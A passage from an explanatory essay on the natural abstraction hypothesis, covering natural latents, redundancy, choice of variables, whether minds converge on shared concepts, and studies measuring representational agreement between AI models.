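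But an exact coarse rule can still leave out details that last. In rule 128, black stretches of eight and nine cells can look identical in the coarse row, even though they differ by one cell in the original until both have shrunk away. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't test how much the discarded detail matters later, so their result supports the weak reading of abstractability but not the strong one.

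### Whether the answer depends on the choice of variables

All these calculations begin with someone dividing the world into variables. Jenner and colleagues objected that a different division, equally complete, can give a different answer. Take the positions of two particles, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. They share −½ log₂(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.74 bits of information. Now describe the same pair by the scaled sum and difference of the positions,

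u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

These have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and a covariance of zero, so they share no information. The new description loses nothing, since we can recover x₁ and x₂ from u and v. Physicists often switch between the two descriptions, because u gives the centre of mass of two particles of equal mass and v gives their separation.

The objection applies equally to Wentworth's network. Each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus a noise term, so a list of the 50,000 noise terms describes the network completely. The noise terms are independent, so in that description two distant neighbourhoods share no information, and the summary has zero dimensions instead of three.

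Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of slicing up the world, because influences travel locally. It makes no sense, he argued, to use variables that mix the states of five widely separated patches of space, and no creature's senses deliver the world in that form. People may still describe each single patch however they like. That freedom is harmless, because reversible changes of description within two patches leave their shared information alone:

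I(g(X); h(Y)) = I(X; Y).

Reversible linear changes also preserve the rank of the covariance table, but they can alter its singular values, which is another reason to rank dimensions by correlation.

Jenner was not convinced that every reasonable change of description breaks up into separate local ones. A centre of mass can combine any number of particles, and physicists consider it natural. He added that many small changes on overlapping patches can together amount to one that mixes a great many variables. The noise terms in the network support his point. Each depends only on a variable and its parents, so the change looks local, but recovering a variable's value from the noise terms may require terms from all over the network. To exclude this description, Wentworth would have to require that each patch's new variables determine the state of that patch by themselves.

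With that requirement, his reply seems good enough for abstractability. Anyone who asks what one place reveals about another has already separated the two places, before choosing any variables. A physicist in the discussion noted that defining the branches of a quantum wavefunction raises the same difficulty, and that several researchers in that field also use locality to settle it. Locality helps less with a company or a currency, whose parts have no obvious positions in space.

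## Gears, trees and justice: from small summaries to shared concepts

If abstractability is true, a mind can predict distant things from a short list of quantities about each system. Different minds could then agree on such a list, but they might not learn the same quantities, and people might not have words for them. Wentworth has looked for a property that makes some summaries easier to share than others, and he proposes redundancy.

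### Many places to read the same number

An observer can work out how fast a gear is turning from any patch of its metal. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth imagines measuring about a hundred atoms in a patch a few nanometres wide and averaging their motion around the gear's centre. Other patches would give nearly the same answer, but the jitter of one atom can't be used to predict the jitter of an atom on the far side. Rotation speed is therefore *redundant information*, meaning that an observer can recover it from many separate parts of the system.

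A hundred atoms are too few to estimate an ordinary gear's motion. At room temperature, iron atoms jitter at about 200 metres per second in any given direction, so the average velocity of a hundred is typically off by about 20 metres per second, which is much faster than an ordinary gear moves. Averaging over a hundred million atoms reduces the error to about two centimetres per second, and a patch of that many is still only a tenth of a micron across.

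To define redundancy exactly, Wentworth discards the state of one part and redraws it at random, using the probabilities that the other parts imply, then repeats this with one part after another. The information that survives is redundant. If the parts are a coin toss and a perfect written record of it, each can always be restored from the other, so the result survives forever. If the record is sometimes wrong, errors build up until almost no information about the original result is left, as with the noisy bits in the chain of coin tosses. Many imperfect copies preserve it much better because their errors partly cancel, as they do among the pieces of string.

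Wentworth then argued that distant parts of a system become independent once an observer knows all the information that survives. That would improve on the Telephone theorem, because one summary would work in every direction. But the argument relies on a result about locality, and Wentworth later told Jenner and colleagues that his proof of it was wrong.

### When one mind's concept translates into another's

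A later theorem does without that step. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a *latent*, a variable that an observer uses to explain them without measuring it directly. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ), so that once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.
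- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), so that an observer can work out Λ from either part alone.

Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium roughly meet both conditions, with temperature as the latent. Measuring either chunk gives nearly the same temperature, and once you know the temperature, knowing about the molecules in one chunk adds almost nothing to what you can predict about the molecules in the other.

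Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the world. They agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ and on the probability of every combination of the two, and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Then Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Bob's latent must contain any information the two parts share, and Alice can work out her natural latent from either part alone, so Bob's latent must determine hers. Redundancy is also necessary for this result. Bob could use the whole of X₁ or the whole of X₂ as his latent, since either satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent can be a function of each only if it is redundant. If both of them use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

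The result also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Knowing one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won a majority in the other. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

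But the theorem does not show that natural latents exist. An earlier essay, also titled *Natural Latents*, gives the example of three tosses of a biased coin. The bias explains everything the tosses have in common, so they are independent once it is known, but nobody can work it out from one toss. Any latent that an observer could read off the first toss would contain at most one bit, essentially the result of that toss. That result can't be recovered from the other two tosses, and knowing it doesn't make them independent, so the three tosses have no natural latent.

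A natural latent also doesn't have to be small. If X₁ and X₂ are identical copies of a full hard disk, their natural latent is the entire contents of the disk. The theorem therefore doesn't support abstractability, and abstractability alone wouldn't guarantee that the latents the theorem requires exist.

It also doesn't guarantee that Bob has a concept of temperature, even if he tracks every molecule of the gas and the temperature is therefore a function of what he knows. Wentworth and Lorell offer a more tentative reason to expect him to have one. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a mind with limited memory would save space by using it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, which makes it attractive to a mind that can't rely on any single observation.

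### Trees, and summaries too big to remember

If only one tree were left on Earth, most of its DNA sequence would not help predict anything far away. But there are many related trees, so what their sequences have in common is relevant wherever one of them grows. Wentworth uses this example to show that a summary can be relevant far away and still be too large for a human mind. For comparison, the earlier *Natural Latents* essay puts the typical dog genome at about 1.2 gigabytes.

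This is compatible with abstractability. The genome is about 10¹⁰ bits, while a medium-sized dog contains about 10²⁷ atoms, so the summary is far smaller than even one of the dogs it describes. But human-compatibility, as Wentworth worded it, requires the summaries to *be* the concepts people use, and people don't think of a dog as its genetic code.

Wentworth's answer is that people can refer to a summary without knowing what is in it. When people first looked at wood under a microscope and learned that trees are made of cells, they didn't conclude that the things outside were "cell-trees" and that real trees had never existed. Their word had referred to something they knew only in part. That seems right about words, but it shifts the claim from what is in people's heads to what their concepts refer to. The *Natural Latents* essay also concedes that it is an open question why people organise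 their thinking around a summary they mostly don't know.

### Justice

A reader of the 2021 proposal found the hypothesis more plausible for "tree" than for "justice". An observer can recover a concept from the world only if the concept depends mostly on the thing it describes. Part of our concept of justice may come from problems that any cooperating creatures would face, such as how to divide food or deal with cheats. But much of it may come from human instincts, which are complicated and owe a lot to accidents of evolution, so another intelligent species might solve the same problems without having anything quite like our concept.

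Wentworth partly agrees. He once put at least 85% probability on the hypothesis being true and the things people care about being natural abstractions. He was less sure that human values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they vary so much between distant cultures.

Even if the reader is right, that doesn't refute abstractability. Ideas about justice affect laws, strikes and wars, so anyone predicting a society needs some summary of them. Wentworth accepts that a concept can become relevant far away only because influential people use it. But the summary might be long, and an observer might have to study human minds in detail to find it. This counts against human-compatibility, and especially against the hope of finding human concepts by analysing the rest of the physical world.

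### A menu of concepts

People's needs affect which concepts they have. A tribe on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. Wentworth thinks needs and values influence which of the available concepts people use, but don't determine which concepts are available. He thinks natural concepts form a nearly discrete set, so a mind either has the concept of a tree or lacks it, with no continuous range of slightly different tree-like concepts in between.

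His main evidence is how quickly people learn words. A one-megabyte image contains eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort them into dogs and non-dogs. Picking out one arbitrary sorting would take about 2^8,000,000 labelled examples. According to the *Natural Latents* essay, people usually work out what someone means by "dog" from one to five examples. So they must already have had a short list of candidates, which they got by noticing patterns in the world. These lists must also largely match between people who have seen different dogs.

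Fast word learning is good evidence that people share concepts, but only weak evidence for abstractability, because the short list of candidate concepts may come from similarities between human brains rather than from the world.

Redundancy alone can't make the set discrete either. Jenner and colleagues point out that a gear's rotation speed ω and temperature T are both redundant, but so is ω^α · T^β for any numbers α and β. Yet people talk about speed and temperature, never about these mixtures. The *Natural Latents* essay suggests that quantities like temperature and pressure stand out because a different set of things shares each one. For example, two gas-filled pistons that push against each other settle at the same pressure but may have different temperatures. If the pistons can only exchange heat, they settle at the same temperature but may have different pressures.

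Critics also doubt that the boundaries between concepts are sharp. One reader expected concepts to vary smoothly with a mind's goals, senses and training, as the best way to compress a picture does. Wentworth replied with the example of a scatter of points that form six clusters. He argued that different methods will draw the edges slightly differently, and a crude method may find only two or three clusters, but none will produce a continuous range from six clusters to one. He makes a similar argument about legal definitions. American law once gave landowners everything above their land without limit, but this changed after the invention of the aeroplane. He thinks people had the same concept of ownership throughout and had defined it badly.

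That reply is hard to test, because almost any change in how people use a word could count as a better definition of the same concept.

Another reader proposed separating two hypotheses. The *useful* version is that the world has a manageable number of good abstractions, and an AI that learned enough of them would probably learn ours too. The *unique* version is that each phenomenon has one natural description. Rival schools within a science seem to count against uniqueness, as does traditional Polynesian navigation. Navigators tracked a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, though it sometimes didn't exist.

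The smallest summary of a system that keeps everything relevant far away is unique, apart from how it is written down. But a mind that can't hold the whole summary must drop part of it, and what it should drop depends on its goals. A vet and a shepherd, for example, might keep different information about dogs. A single shared summary is therefore most plausible for things like gases and gears, whose summaries anyone can remember in full, and least plausible for things like dogs and justice.

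### Do different minds converge?

Alfred Harwood, in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost always because the minds are alike. His example is a game on a board of 36 black or white squares. A player moves a cursor, flips colours, and scores for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for each square, but one that has to be short will group the squares into "top half" and "bottom half". Another short program that scores for white squares around the rim and black ones in the middle will group them into "rim" and "middle". The two short programs have the same board, senses and memory but end up with different concepts.

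In the discussion that followed, Wentworth accepted that minds must share an environment, but not that they need similar goals or similar constraints on memory. He said that one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to show that minds with such differences don't converge, even when they are highly capable and have to deal with many kinds of task. Different senses only raise the level of capability required. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, but they developed concepts of both as their science improved. A mind could avoid natural abstractions by calculating everything in full detail, which is correct but takes a lot of computation, or by using a bad simplification, which takes little computation but gives wrong answers. Wentworth expects reasoning that is both correct and efficient to use natural abstractions.

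The board game doesn't test this very well. Its starting colours are random, so no square gives any information about another, and the board has no short summary. "Top half" comes entirely from the scoring rule. Another reader added that if both programs played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. Harwood's broader point is still a good one, because if a mind turns out to lack some natural concept, Wentworth can say that it wasn't "highly capable".

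Harwood suggests keeping abstractability and dropping convergence. General relativity may be the best theory of gravity, but an agent that gets everything it wants using Newton's laws has no reason to learn it.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, published in May 2026, develops this position with an analogy from biology. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast, and water resists them in the same way. But their shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look quite different. The essay likewise predicts that minds will agree on concepts when they learn from similar data under similar pressures, and may stop agreeing when either changes.

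Its main example is image classifiers. A standard classifier labels ordinary photographs of apples as people do, but a change to the pixels that people barely notice can make it label an apple as a toaster with high confidence. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same picture, and the changes needed to fool them began to make sense to people. For example, the change that turned an elephant into a dinosaur made the elephant green and added spikes. The human-like concept therefore emerged only under an extra constraint that ordinary training lacks.

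One commenter objected that the most important pressures are nearly universal, since every mind needs to predict well and to save time and memory. The commenter would find the hypothesis too weak to be interesting if convergence required much more than that. The classifiers suggest that convergence does require more, at least for vision.

This case is evidence against a strong form of convergence, but not against abstractability. The essay accepts that the world sometimes has small, stable summaries and counts them as one cause of agreement.

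### Measuring agreement between AI models

Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues as evidence that AI models converge. The study proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that more capable models represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from text and others from images. Gröger, Wen and Brbić re-examined the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from their university, EPFL, they began by asking why two random, untrained models should get a similarity score above zero.

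They found two causes. When a model uses many numbers to represent each item, chance resemblances add up. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model on 1,024 images with matching texts. To correct each score, they repeatedly shuffled the texts among the images, recalculated the best match each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. They then measured how strongly the scores rose with the language model's capability.

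| Measure of similarity | What it compares | Correlation with capability | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall arrangement of the items | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours | Which ten items are closest to each item | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Two models would share only about 1% of an item's ten nearest neighbours by chance, whatever their size, so this measure needed little correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree about which items are close together, but found little evidence that models converge on the overall arrangement. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis rather than a refutation.

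Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the negative half of that conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*, where they argue that the correction can remove a real trend. Larger models may have some layers with very high chance scores, and the correction subtracts roughly the highest of these from the best match, even if that match came from another layer. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose a middle layer or the last layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They consider convergence on the overall arrangement an open question.

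*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports convergence in large-scale structure, using the shortest network of links that connects all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared were between nearest neighbours, so this mostly repeats the local result. The local agreement is also fairly coarse. In another study they discuss, the overlap in neighbours collapsed when the number of items grew and the number of neighbours stayed fixed, though they attribute at least part of this to the finer scale of comparison.

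Agreement about neighbours is evidence for convergence. But all these models learned from material that people wrote, photographed or selected, and some of the vision models learned directly from captions. So the experiments can't separate the structure of the world from the habits of the people who described it. They also don't measure how small a summary of any physical system can be, so neither result is evidence for or against abstractability.

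### The same information in an unreadable form

Two minds might have the same information and still be unable to understand each other. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling rule that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. If Alice stores X and Bob stores the scrambled version f(X), they have the same information in the technical sense that each record is a function of the other. But Bob's computer might run for longer than the age of the universe without recovering X. If Alice instead stored X scrambled by a different rule of this kind, neither could read the other's record.

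This objection applies directly to the 2025 theorem, which guarantees that a translation exists but puts no limit on the time needed to compute it. Wentworth agreed with the objection when Jenner and colleagues raised it in 2023, and said the representation of abstractions was his main topic of work at the time. Two neural networks could each arrive at a format that is convenient for itself but very hard to convert into the other's. Deliberate codes are probably not the main worry, because a mind with limited computing power would have little reason to scramble its own concepts.

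If that happens, it would threaten both human-compatibility and convergence, since people would gain little from having the same information as an AI if they couldn't read it. Abstractability is less threatened because it concerns only how much information reaches distant places. The format isn't a problem for a gas either, because anyone who knows the speeds of the molecules can find their kinetic energy by adding up ½mv².
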